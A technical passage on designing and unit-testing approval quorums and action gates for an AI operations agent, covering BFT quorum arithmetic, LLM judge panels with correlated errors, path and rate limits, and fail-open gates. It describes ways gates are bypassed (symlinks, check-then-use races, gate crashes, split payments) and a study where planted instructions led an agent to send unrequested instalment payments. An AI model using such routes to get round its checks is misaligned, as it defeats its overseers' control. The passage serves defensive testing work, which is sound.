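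The requirements are weaker for a single gate that sees every approval and makes one decision. It needs $k > f$, so that at least one honest engineer has approved, and $k \le n - f$, so that the honest engineers can act alone. Castro and Liskov use the first condition when a client accepts a result after $f+1$ matching replies from different replicas. Requiring two approvals from three engineers meets both conditions when one key is stolen. For the agent in two data centres, the team would need three approvals from four engineers to tolerate the same theft.

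### Rounding errors

Programmers often write a threshold as a fraction of the group, which has to become a whole number. If the code accepts "at least $n/2$" approvals, a group of four needs only two, so two separate pairs can approve two competing plans. In a group of three, at least 1.5 approvals means two, so every test with three engineers passes and the fault appears when the team hires a fourth. The correct threshold is "more than $n/2$", which in Python is a minimum of `n // 2 + 1`, where `//` divides and rounds down.

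A two-thirds rule causes a different problem if the programmer writes it as 0.67. For three engineers, $0.67 \times 3 = 2.01$, which rounds up to three. The gate then requires all three approvals instead of the intended two, so one sleeping engineer can block the switch.

Writing 0.66 instead gives the right threshold for every group below 50. At 50 members the product is exactly 33, but two thirds of 50, rounded up, is 34. A group of that size should tolerate 16 faulty members, but two quorums of 33 may share only $2 \times 33 - 50 = 16$ people, all of whom could be faulty. The whole-number expression `(2 * n + 2) // 3` avoids both errors because it gives two thirds of $n$, rounded up, for every group size.

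### The Istanbul BFT quorum

Istanbul BFT (IBFT) is a consensus protocol, which computers use to agree on the next block of a blockchain. The company AMIS developed it around early 2017 for private networks, in which a known set of computers called validators vote on each block. *Correctness Analysis of Istanbul Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Saltini and Hyland-Wood, 2019) reports that a single hosting provider had deployed it on about 470 networks.

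IBFT assumes that up to $f = \lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ of its $n$ validators may be faulty, where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the quorum at $2f + 1$. Any two quorums of $q$ validators share at least $2q - n - f$ honest ones, or possibly none if the result is negative. The table applies this formula to the original quorum and to the one Saltini and Hyland-Wood propose, $\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

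| Members ($n$) | Faults allowed ($f$) | Original quorum ($2f+1$) | Honest members sure to be in the overlap | Proposed quorum ($\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$) | Honest members sure to be in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

A quorum of three is too small for five or six validators when one may be faulty. With five, the first three and the last three share only the middle validator, which may be the faulty one. With six, they share nobody, so the count alone would not stop two honest groups from approving different blocks. A quorum of four fixes both cases, because any two quorums share at least three of five validators or two of six, and only one of those can be faulty. Honest validators can also reach a quorum of four on their own, because there are at least four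 of them in a group of five and five in a group of six.

The quorum $2f+1$ is safe only when $n = 3f+1$, as in groups of 4, 7 or 10. Castro and Liskov assume that number "for simplicity", since extra replicas add messages without making the system tolerate more faults. IBFT adapted their algorithm but let validators join and leave, so a network could easily have five or six. Saltini and Hyland-Wood do not explain how the mismatch arose. The most likely explanation is that the developers kept the formula and dropped the condition that made it safe. Malkhi and Reiter had given a correct formula nearly twenty years earlier, and their quorum equals $\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$ whenever $f$ is as large as the group can tolerate.

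The problem is worse with only two or three validators, because $f$ is zero and the quorum is one, so any validator can finalise a block alone. If a team copied the formula into the operations agent, Asha could switch the database by herself.

A short test finds the defect without anyone having to know the right threshold in advance:

```python
from ops_agent import quorum_size

def test_quorums_are_safe_and_reachable():
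    for n in range(1, 101):
        f = (n - 1) // 3
        q = quorum_size(n)
        assert 2 * q - n > f, f"unsafe overlap for n={n}"
        assert q <= n - f, f"cannot proceed for n={n}"
```

The loop uses the pair of inequalities as its oracle and checks them for every group size up to 100. With the original IBFT formula, the test fails at $n = 2$. A programmer who checked only a few expected values at the textbook sizes of four and seven would have missed the error.

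IBFT had other faults besides its quorum, so a test of the threshold would not have made the protocol safe. Saltini and Hyland-Wood prove that it could finalise two different blocks even with four validators, where the original quorum is correct. In their scenario, malformed votes make some honest validators abandon a block that another has already finalised. They also show that a single stopped validator could leave the rest permanently stuck under either quorum formula. The new quorum is one of six changes they list for safety, and it is meant to let the protocol tolerate as many faults as possible.

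Moniz (2020), in *The Istanbul BFT Consensus Algorithm*, reports that a revision of the protocol removed the first proposal's safety faults but introduced deadlocks, and he gives a corrected algorithm with proofs. *IBFT 2.0* (2019) describes another successor, whose safety proof begins with the lemma that any two quorums share an honest validator. The lemma concerns only the threshold, and a unit test can check it for each group size. The rest of the proof concerns the order in which messages arrive, which tests of a counting function do not cover.

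### Tests for counting approvals

The operations agent has a fixed threshold of two, so most of its possible defects are in what the gate counts. The three on-call engineers are Asha, Tomas and Mei. Every approval in the table has a valid signature and matches the request.

| Approvals presented | Expected result | Defect the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| Asha only | Rejected | A threshold that is too low |
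| Asha and Tomas, then Asha and Mei, then Tomas and Mei | Accepted each time | A threshold that is too high, or code that always needs one particular engineer |
| All three | Accepted | A comparison with "exactly two" in place of "at least two" |
| Two from Asha, with different IDs | Rejected | Code that counts approvals instead of people |
| Asha and Ravi, who left the rota last week | Rejected | An outdated list of members, or no membership check |
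| Asha at 02:14 and Tomas at 02:17, though Asha went off call at 02:15 | Rejected | A membership check only when each approval arrives |
| None, with an empty rota | Rejected | A threshold that drops to zero when the group is empty |
| Weighted votes whose total is too large for the number type | An error, and no switch | Arithmetic that silently overflows |

Several of these cases fit into one test function, which the testing tool pytest runs once for each row of data:

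```python
import pytest
from ops_agent import quorum_met

ON_CALL = {"asha", "tomas", "mei"}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("signers, expected", [
    (["asha"], False),
    (["asha", "tomas"], True),
    (["asha", "mei"], True),
    (["tomas", "mei"], True),
    (["asha", "tomas", "mei"], True),
    (["asha", "asha"], False),
    (["asha", "ravi"], False),
])
def test_two_of_three(signers, expected):
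    assert quorum_met(signers, members=ON_CALL, needed=2) == expected
```

The duplicate test needs two separate approvals from Asha, each with its own ID. If the test presented one approval twice, the replay check might reject the second copy, and the test would pass even if the counting code would have counted Asha twice. The counting code can't rely on comparing signatures to find duplicates, because many signing programs use a fresh random number each time, so Asha's two signatures on the same text can differ. If Asha has one key on her laptop and another on her phone, another test should sign with both keys and check that they count as one vote.

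Saltini and Hyland-Wood's specification of IBFT explicitly allows a validator to count a set of votes only if each vote comes from a different sender. The specification also prevents membership from changing in the middle of a vote. Each validator works out the validator list for the next block from the blocks already in the chain, so honest validators with the same chain use the same list.

The operations agent instead requires approvers to still be on call when the switch takes effect. Either rule can work, but the threshold and the member list must come from the same moment. Suppose the team required a simple majority and grew from three engineers to five during a vote. If the gate calculated the threshold from the old list and checked names against the new one, two of the five could authorise the switch.

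The overlap formula also assumes a single list of approvers. If the whole rota changes at 02:15, two outgoing engineers may approve a switch in one data centre while two incoming engineers approve the opposite in the other. Each pair meets the two-of-three quorum, but the pairs have no member in common. A team that runs two copies of the harness could add a rota version to the signed text, alongside the existing configuration version, but it would also have to ensure that both copies moved to the new rota together. An integration test with two gates and two rotas can show whether they do.

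An empty group is easy to overlook because nobody creates one on purpose, but a failed request to the rota service can produce one. For $n = 0$, $\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$ is zero, so the gate would open with no approvals. The simple-majority formula requires one approval, which an empty group can't supply, so the gate stays closed. The safest course is to reject an empty list before calculating the threshold.

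Overflow matters when votes have weights, for example when members of a network vote in proportion to their deposits. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. If two members each have a weight of two billion, the true total is four billion, but in a language such as Java the result wraps round to −294,967,296. A majority threshold calculated from that total is negative, so a proposal with no votes passes. Python's integers grow as needed, so a test that adds the weights in Python would miss the fault if another program calculates the real total. The test has to run that program's code, with weights near the upper limit.

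### Five keys from two organisations

All these tests take $f$, the number of faulty members, as given, but many members can fail together. Sky Mavis built the Ronin Network, a blockchain for its game Axie Infinity, with a bridge for moving currency to and from the larger Ethereum blockchain. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the bridge had nine validators and required five of them to sign each withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, someone who held enough of the validators' private keys forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks put the loss at roughly $625 million.

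Five different keys on the current list had signed, so correct vote-counting code would have accepted the withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reported that the attacker controlled four Ronin validators and one linked to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. Blockworks quotes the official statement, which describes the four as Sky Mavis's own. The weakness was that two organisations together held enough of the nine keys to approve a withdrawal.

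For a single decision, the threshold must exceed the number of members that can fail together. If a break-in at Sky Mavis could expose all four of its keys, then $f$ was at least four, and a threshold of five left a margin of one. No threshold could have made the arrangement robust, because with $n = 9$ and $f = 4$, the overlap condition requires a quorum of at least seven, while the condition for continuing work allows at most five.

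The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* names poor governance as the root cause and contrasts the nine validators with Ethereum's 300,000. Who owned the keys probably mattered more than how many there were. Nine keys held by nine unconnected organisations would have been much harder to collect, and a network of 900 validators would have had much the same problem if one company ran 400 of them from one office.

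Malkhi and Reiter warned early on that servers in the same administrative domain may be captured together, so they describe faults as sets of members and not only as a number. Castro and Liskov assume independent failures. To make that assumption hold against attackers, they recommend that each replica run different software and have a different root password and administrator.

If the configuration records an owner for each key, a unit test can calculate the smallest number of owners who together hold a quorum and fail if that number is too low. For Ronin, it would have been two. But the result is only reliable if the recorded owners really control the keys, and the test does not detect whether two owners keep their keys with the same hosting company.

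Ronin's *Back to Building* adds that nobody noticed the theft for six days because the team had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The post also promised that the new bridge would not release such large sums without human involvement. Such a limit applies to the action no matter who signed it, so it can still help after an attacker has obtained a quorum of keys.

### Language models as voters

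A team might want several language models to vote on routine requests instead of waking an engineer. Researchers already use panels of models to judge text, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. A panel helps much less if its models tend to make the same ones.

Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict on 10% of requests, and the gate follows any two that agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

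$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

so the vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's errors are shared by all three. On 5% of requests all of them are wrong together. On the remaining 95%, each model errs separately with probability $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The chance of a wrong verdict becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95\left[3(0.053)^2(0.947) + (0.053)^3\right] \approx 0.058$$

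The error rate of 5.8% is about twice the rate calculated by assuming independent errors. Adding voters barely lowers it. With nine models and a threshold of five, independent errors would give a wrong verdict about 0.09% of the time, but with the same shared errors the rate stays at about 5%. The vote-counting code is identical in all these cases and passes the same tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models share errors. The study used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random.

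Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A team that chose voters from different companies could therefore still end up with two that make nearly the same errors.

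These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. In a vote to allow or reject an action there is only one wrong answer, so a team needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same request. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli recorded each model's errors and calculated the correlation between every pair, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average $\bar\phi$ then gives an effective number of independent votes among $k$ models:

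$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can never raise it above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole set. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

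The test material may exaggerate the problem for an operations agent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority of the 100 labels as the truth, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a different task, comparing pairs of answers, and differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset. The human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

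Two other papers report similar numbers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten models amount to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for online shopping, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt amount to about 2.6 effective votes.

The two papers differ on how much mixing model families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* concludes that family, prompt style and training seed do not explain the shared errors, although one of its datasets showed a clear difference between families. Even a correlation of 0.34 limits a panel to about three effective votes, so mixing families is worthwhile but leaves the votes far from independent.

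Results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's panel was only 0.2 percentage points better than the best single model on the main dataset, and worse on two others, while the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every individual judge. A team rarely knows beforehand which model will be best on its own requests, so a panel may still be reasonable protection against choosing a poor one.

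The made-up example, in which half of the errors are shared, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, somewhat higher than these studies' averages. At Kohli's 0.39, the same calculation gives a wrong verdict 5.2% of the time, still much closer to the example's 5.8% than to the 2.8% for independent errors. None of the studies had models approve actions on live systems, so the correlation for an operations agent is unknown. It could be higher, because all three voters would probably read the same alert and log lines, and one misleading line could lead them all to the wrong verdict. A team can estimate the correlation by running the voters on past requests whose correct verdicts it knows and counting how often they are wrong together. This is a model evaluation, and its result applies only to similar requests.

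People or programs that work separately are not necessarily independent either. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper, points out that developers who write separate versions of the same program tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Similarly, if on-call engineers Asha and Tomas both rely on the model's summary of the outage, one wrong sentence in it can mislead them both and produce a quorum.

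## Boundary enforcement: testing that an action stays within its limits

Some limits should hold no matter how many engineers approve. The operations agent may not delete /srv/data/orders.db, even with two valid signatures. Other limits apply to actions that need no approval, such as clearing cached files at night. In both cases the gate compares the request with a boundary the team set in advance, an approach whose theory is more than fifty years old.

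Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing systems could keep strangers out but gave little protection against a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

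- It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without it, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also broken into it. Anderson thought such break-in exercises were a poor substitute for analysis, since a team's failure to find a flaw doesn't show that the system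 is secure.

The model in an agent resembles Anderson's legitimate user in that it is supposed to make requests, some of which may be harmful. The reference monitor depends on the system having identified its users correctly, which the signature checks are meant to do in the operations agent.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection. One is complete mediation, where the system checks every access to every object. Another is fail-safe defaults, where the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. If a gate uses a list of permitted tools and a programmer forgets to include a harmless one, the agent can't use that tool and somebody soon complains. If the gate uses a list of forbidden tools and the programmer forgets a dangerous one, nobody may notice until the agent uses it.

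Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection code to be small and simple, because ordinary use doesn't reveal its errors. Most users never try an improper access path, so one left open by mistake can go unnoticed for years. Unit tests can try those paths on purpose. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive" in practice, though some of the other principles had become standard.

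### The gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate for AI agents as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{state}) \to \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The gate doesn't call a model or change anything. For the operations agent, the state includes the file system, a record of recent actions, the clock and the approvals on file.

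The function also needs a result for tools that its author never considered. Reddy and colleagues run several gates in order and carry out the call if none of them rejects it, so a new tool works without any check until someone writes a gate for it. Fail-safe defaults would require rejecting the call unless a rule allows it. A one-line test can show which default a harness uses by requesting a tool that no rule mentions, such as "format_disk", and expecting a rejection.

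### Limits on files

The agent may delete files under /srv/cache. The simplest check, whether the path begins with "/srv/cache", would also allow it to delete "/srv/cache-old/report.csv", which is in a separate directory. *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for the code scanner CodeQL, describes this mistake and gives it a severity of 9.3. The gate should compare the path part by part, so that it rejects this path because "cache-old" is not equal to "cache".

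The gate also has to know where the path leads. Two dots stand for the parent directory, so /srv/cache/../data/orders.db leads to /srv/data/orders.db. A symbolic link, which is an entry in the file system that points to another place, can have the same effect. A coding rule from SEI, a software research institute, warns that a link may appear to be in the permitted directory and pass the check while the program acts on a file elsewhere. The gate therefore has to resolve the path, which means following links and removing dots, before comparing it:

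```python
from pathlib import Path

def may_delete(path, root):
    target, root = Path(path).resolve(), Path(root).resolve()
    return target != root and target.is_relative_to(root)
```

The tests build a small copy of the directories, including a link from the cache to the data directory:

```python
import pytest
from ops_agent import may_delete

@pytest.fixture
def srv(tmp_path):
    for name in ["cache/thumbnails", "cache-old", "data"]:
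        (tmp_path / name).mkdir(parents=True)
    (tmp_path / "cache/shortcut").symlink_to(tmp_path / "data")
    return tmp_path

@pytest.mark.parametrize("path, expected", [
    ("cache/thumbnails/old.jpg", True),
    ("cache", False),
    ("cache-old/report.csv", False),
    ("cache/../data/orders.db", False),
    ("cache/shortcut/orders.db", False),
])
def test_deletions_stay_in_cache(srv, path, expected):
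    assert may_delete(srv / path, root=srv / "cache") == expected
```

The path "cache" lies exactly at the limit. The agent may delete the directory's contents but not the directory itself. Because `is_relative_to` treats a directory as being inside itself, the function needs a separate comparison to reject this path.

The last three paths expose different mistakes. A gate that compares paths as text accepts "cache-old". A gate that compares them part by part without resolving them accepts both the path with dots and the link. A gate that removes the dots but doesn't follow links accepts only the link. The corrected Java code in CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote* compares paths part by part, but it removes dots without looking at the file system, so a team that copied it into a gate would still need to resolve links.

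After the check, the harness should pass the resolved path to the tool. Suppose /srv/data/shortcut is a link to a file in the cache. The resolved path is inside the cache, so the gate allows the deletion. But a delete command that receives the original path removes the link itself, which is outside the cache.

### Limits on hosts, amounts and rates

Suppose the team later also lets the agent fetch pages from status.example.com, enlarge the disk by up to 50 GB a day, and restart a service up to three times in any ten minutes. In the table, the agent has already added 20 GB today and restarted the service at 02:12, 02:15 and 02:19.

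| Request | Expected result | Defect the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| A page on status.example.com | Allowed | A gate that rejects everything |
| A page on status.example.com.other.example | Rejected | A comparison of only the beginning of the name |
| A page on mystatus.example.com | Rejected | A comparison of only the end of the name |
| A page on the permitted host that redirects to another host | Rejected at the redirect | A check of only the first address |
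| 30 GB more disk space | Allowed | "Less than" in place of "at most" |
| 31 GB more disk space | Rejected | A limit on each request but not on the daily total |
| −10 GB, or a value that is not a number | Rejected | A comparison that invalid values pass |
| A restart at 02:21:59 | Rejected | A counter that starts again at 02:20 |
| The same restart after the harness itself has restarted | Rejected | A counter kept only in memory |
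| A restart at 02:22:00 | Allowed | A restart that stays in the count too long |

To test values exactly at the limit, the team has to decide what its rule means. "Up to three times in any ten minutes" doesn't make clear whether a restart from exactly ten minutes ago still counts. The table is based on the assumption that it doesn't.

The gate should define which amounts it permits and reject everything else, including NaN, Python's special number for undefined results. Python's JSON parser accepts NaN by default, and every size comparison with NaN is false. A gate written as "reject if the amount is greater than 30" therefore lets NaN through, while one written as "allow if the amount is greater than 0 and at most 30" rejects it.

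An agent can also get around a limit on single requests by making many small ones. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a gate in a simulated bank. The gate's rules restricted who could receive money but not how much. In one task the user had only asked a question, but planted instructions told the agent to send money in instalments. The agent made four payments of $10,000, and the gate allowed them because the payees were already in the account's history. A cap on the daily total could have stopped the later payments, and a test for such a cap needs a sequence of requests.

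### When the gate itself breaks

A gate can break before it reaches a decision, for example because the rota service does not answer. The harness then fails closed if it rejects the request and fails open if it allows it. Microsoft's specification, described earlier, requires the first. The test replaces the gate with one that always raises an error:

```python
def test_broken_gate_does_not_switch_database():
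    def broken_gate(tool, args, state):
        raise TimeoutError("rota service did not answer")

    database = RecordingDatabase()
    approvals = [signed_approval(name, "switch_database", "backup",
                                 signed_at="02:14")
                 for name in ("asha", "tomas")]

    result = run_turn(model=ScriptedModel(), database=database,
                      gate=broken_gate, approvals=approvals, now="02:16")

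    assert result.reason == "gate error"
    assert database.switches == []
```

Similar tests should cover a gate that takes too long and one that returns nothing. In Python, a function that ends without a `return` statement returns `None`. A harness that stops only when the verdict equals "reject" would then let the action proceed, so it should fail closed by continuing only when the verdict equals "allow".

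A gate can also fail open without any error. Yu and colleagues distinguish a precondition, which blocks a call until some fact holds, from a prohibition, which blocks a call while some fact holds. "Switch only if the backup is healthy" is a precondition, and "do not switch if the backup is unhealthy" is a prohibition. If the health report is missing, the precondition blocks the switch but the prohibition allows it. A test can expose this difference by removing the report.

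In simulated tasks with the messaging program Slack, one prohibition never applied because it checked an argument that the tool didn't have. Attacks got harmful calls through in 15 of 105 trials. Once the rule checked the right argument, none did, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%, because the broader rule also blocked legitimate messages.

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If one of their gates raises an error, the harness records the error and carries out the call. They chose this so that a programming mistake in a gate would not block legitimate work.

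The objection is that errors don't occur at random. Unusual input is more likely than ordinary input to crash a gate, and also to accompany a harmful request. Anyone who finds an input that crashes the gate can use it to bypass the gate. This design also weakens Reddy and colleagues' claim that a gate in their method blocks a known forbidden action whenever its rule applies, because the gate must also run without error.

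Failing open was reasonable in their experiment because the database was simulated and crashes would have distorted the measurement of how gates affect success. It is also defensible when the tool enforces the same rule itself, or when a wrong action is easy to reverse and a delay is harmful. Restarting a service during an outage may fit that last case, but deleting files and switching databases do not, and an engineer can do either by hand if the gate breaks. The team can choose separately for each action and test each choice. If the gate fails open, the test should also check that the harness records the error, because otherwise the protection could be missing for weeks unnoticed.

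### Four gates in an airline simulation

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the written policy forbids it. An agent can cancel an ineligible booking, receive no error and report success. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent like this. Four gates checked cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

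The model attempted 50 tasks five times each. It completed 29.6% of attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave a gain of 12.3 points. The share of tasks the model completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In the first run, 25 of the 31 additional completed attempts came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, which is where most of the gain should fall if the gates caused it.

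A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because the interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and they did not repeat the experiment. The results do show that the stronger model also attempted forbidden changes.

The researchers attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. They compared each rejection with the benchmark's reference solution, and all 161 rejections by this gate were correct. When they removed one gate at a time from a set of five, only removing this one lowered the success rate, by about two points. That small drop alone is weak support for such a strong claim. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. A few unit tests with legitimate baggage requests might have exposed the problem before the experiment.

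Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and evaluated them on a single set of tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The gates helped only where the tools did no checking. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though chance could explain the difference. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests. The operations agent's tools are more like the airline's, because a delete command removes any file that the operating system lets it remove.

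### Every route to a protected action

Even a perfect gate can't prevent an action if the agent can bypass it. The operations agent might delete a file through its `delete_file` tool, through a general tool that runs shell commands, or by scheduling a clean-up job. Programmers can easily create such overlapping routes as they add tools.

Complete mediation becomes testable once the team lists the routes. In the test below, `ROUTES` maps the name of each route to a short function that tries to delete a file by that route:

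```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", ROUTES)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("gate, survives",
                         [(reject_all, True), (allow_all, False)])
def test_every_route_obeys_the_gate(route, gate, survives, tmp_path):
    file = tmp_path / "old.jpg"
    file.touch()
    ROUTES[route](make_harness(gate=gate), file)
    assert file.exists() == survives

def test_every_tool_has_been_considered():
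    assert set(ROUTES) | CANNOT_DELETE == set(all_tools())
```

The first test runs each route with a gate that rejects everything, and the file must survive. This is stronger than checking that the route calls the gate, because a route could call the gate and ignore the result. The run with a gate that allows everything confirms that the route can delete the file. Without that run, a route with a misspelled command would appear safe only because the command failed.

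The second test compares the list with the tools the harness offers. `CANNOT_DELETE` holds the tools that somebody has reviewed and found unable to delete files. The test fails if a programmer adds a tool without putting it in one of the two lists.

Neither test can find a route that bypasses the list of tools, such as a library that deletes its own temporary files. The team can reduce that risk by giving permission to delete files only to one small program that contains the gate, so the operating system blocks all other routes. That program also comes closer to Anderson's requirements, since it is small and the rest of the harness can't modify it. A small gate may even be simple enough that the team can prove mathematically that it follows its rules.

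### The gap between checking and using

The gate checks a request before the tool acts, and the file system can change in between. Suppose the gate resolves /srv/cache/thumbnails/old.jpg and finds it inside the cache. Before the deletion, another program replaces the directory "thumbnails" with a link to /srv/data/images. The tool then follows the same path and deletes /srv/data/images/old.jpg, which is outside the cache.

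Tests of the separate pieces miss this fault because nothing changes while they run. The gate's answer is right for the file system at the time of the check, and the tool deletes exactly the path it receives. The fault appears only when the file system changes between the check and the deletion, so a test has to make that change on purpose. The programmer can add a hook to the harness that runs a function between the two steps. The test uses the hook to swap the directory for a link, then checks that the file in /srv/data/images still exists.

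Checking twice only shortens the gap between the check and the action. It is better to check and use the same object. On Linux, for example, a program can open a directory, check which one it has opened, and delete a file relative to that open directory. The program still refers to the original directory even if someone replaces it with a link.

As with used approvals, two requests that arrive together can both pass a rate limit. If the limit is three restarts and two have already happened, both requests can read a count of two and proceed, making four. The harness has to check and increase the count in one step that no other request can interrupt. A test can pause two requests right after they read the count, release them together and check that only one more restart happens.

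An approval may not fit a retry, because the situation or the call may have changed since the first attempt. In NOMOS, each user confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent needs a new confirmation after a failure. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent retrying by itself can end up making a call very different from the one the user approved. A test for the operations agent would make the first database switch fail and check that a second attempt with the same approvals does not run.

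### Code gates and model verifiers

A team can also have a second model judge each request. Yu and colleagues compared this approach with NOMOS, which converts a written policy into gate rules. A model extracts candidate rules from the policy once, ordinary code repairs or discards the defective ones, and the gate then runs without any model. For the second-model approach, they rebuilt a verifier from an earlier system, PolicyGuard. Its model reads the whole conversation before every call that would change something. They tested both on τ²-bench's airline tasks.

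| | Code gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Work per decision | 3 microseconds on average | One model call |
| Model calls for checking in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
| Attempts completed | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed five times out of five | 32.0% | 38.0% |

Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but the two approaches may still differ, since the interval for the last row runs from 6 points in favour of the gate to 18 points in favour of the verifier. The result also depended on the verifier's model. With a model that Yu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, the last figure fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. The comparison measures completed tasks, not which approach stops more violations.

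A code gate can be unit tested, and it is also hard to influence with words. The NOMOS gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this" has no effect. On the airline tasks, it reduced the share of changes that broke the encoded rules from 66.3% to 2.6%.

A model can be useful for checking actions because many rules depend on meaning. One NOMOS rule for the simulated bank requires the user to have requested a change. For most changes, the code searches the user's messages for a verb such as "update" or "pay", but it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. It can't determine which payment the user wanted. In 8 of 288 trials with planted instructions, the gate allowed the agent to send a payment the user hadn't requested to someone in the account's history. A model that read the conversation might have detected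 that the user hadn't requested these payments.

Models are less reliable on exact limits. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 calls, its verdict differed from that of their rule-based checker on 77, and in 30 of those the transcript showed that the model was wrong about the facts. In four cases it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour deadline. Code makes that comparison correctly every time, and a test with a booking made exactly 24 hours earlier can confirm it.

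The operations agent can use both code and a model to check requests. Code should enforce the limits on files, hosts, amounts and rates. A model can then review the requests that pass and reject those that make no sense in context, but it should not be able to approve a request that the code has rejected. A mistake by the model could then block useful work but could not widen the agent's limits.

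### Deterministic gates with wrong rules

A deterministic gate applies its rules consistently even when they are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that decides whether agents may use particular tools by applying logical rules to recorded facts, and notes that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact still leads to a wrong decision.

The model in NOMOS turned the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The code that checks the candidate rules removed this defect. Without that code, 8 of the 14 airline rules in one experiment, and 3 of the 5 shop rules, could never have worked.

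The finished rule still contained another mistake. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights in a basic economy booking but permits cabin upgrades, and the rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues' handwritten reference rules contained the same misreading, so they agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals in a replay of earlier conversations. The researchers found the error only when a model reviewed the refusals against the full policy. A second set of rules is a poor test oracle if its author reads the policy in the same way.

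Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian's rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with a sequence of actions. The full set of rules gave the right answer in all 20. They designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this result shows that the code matches the intended policy but not that the policy covers other situations.

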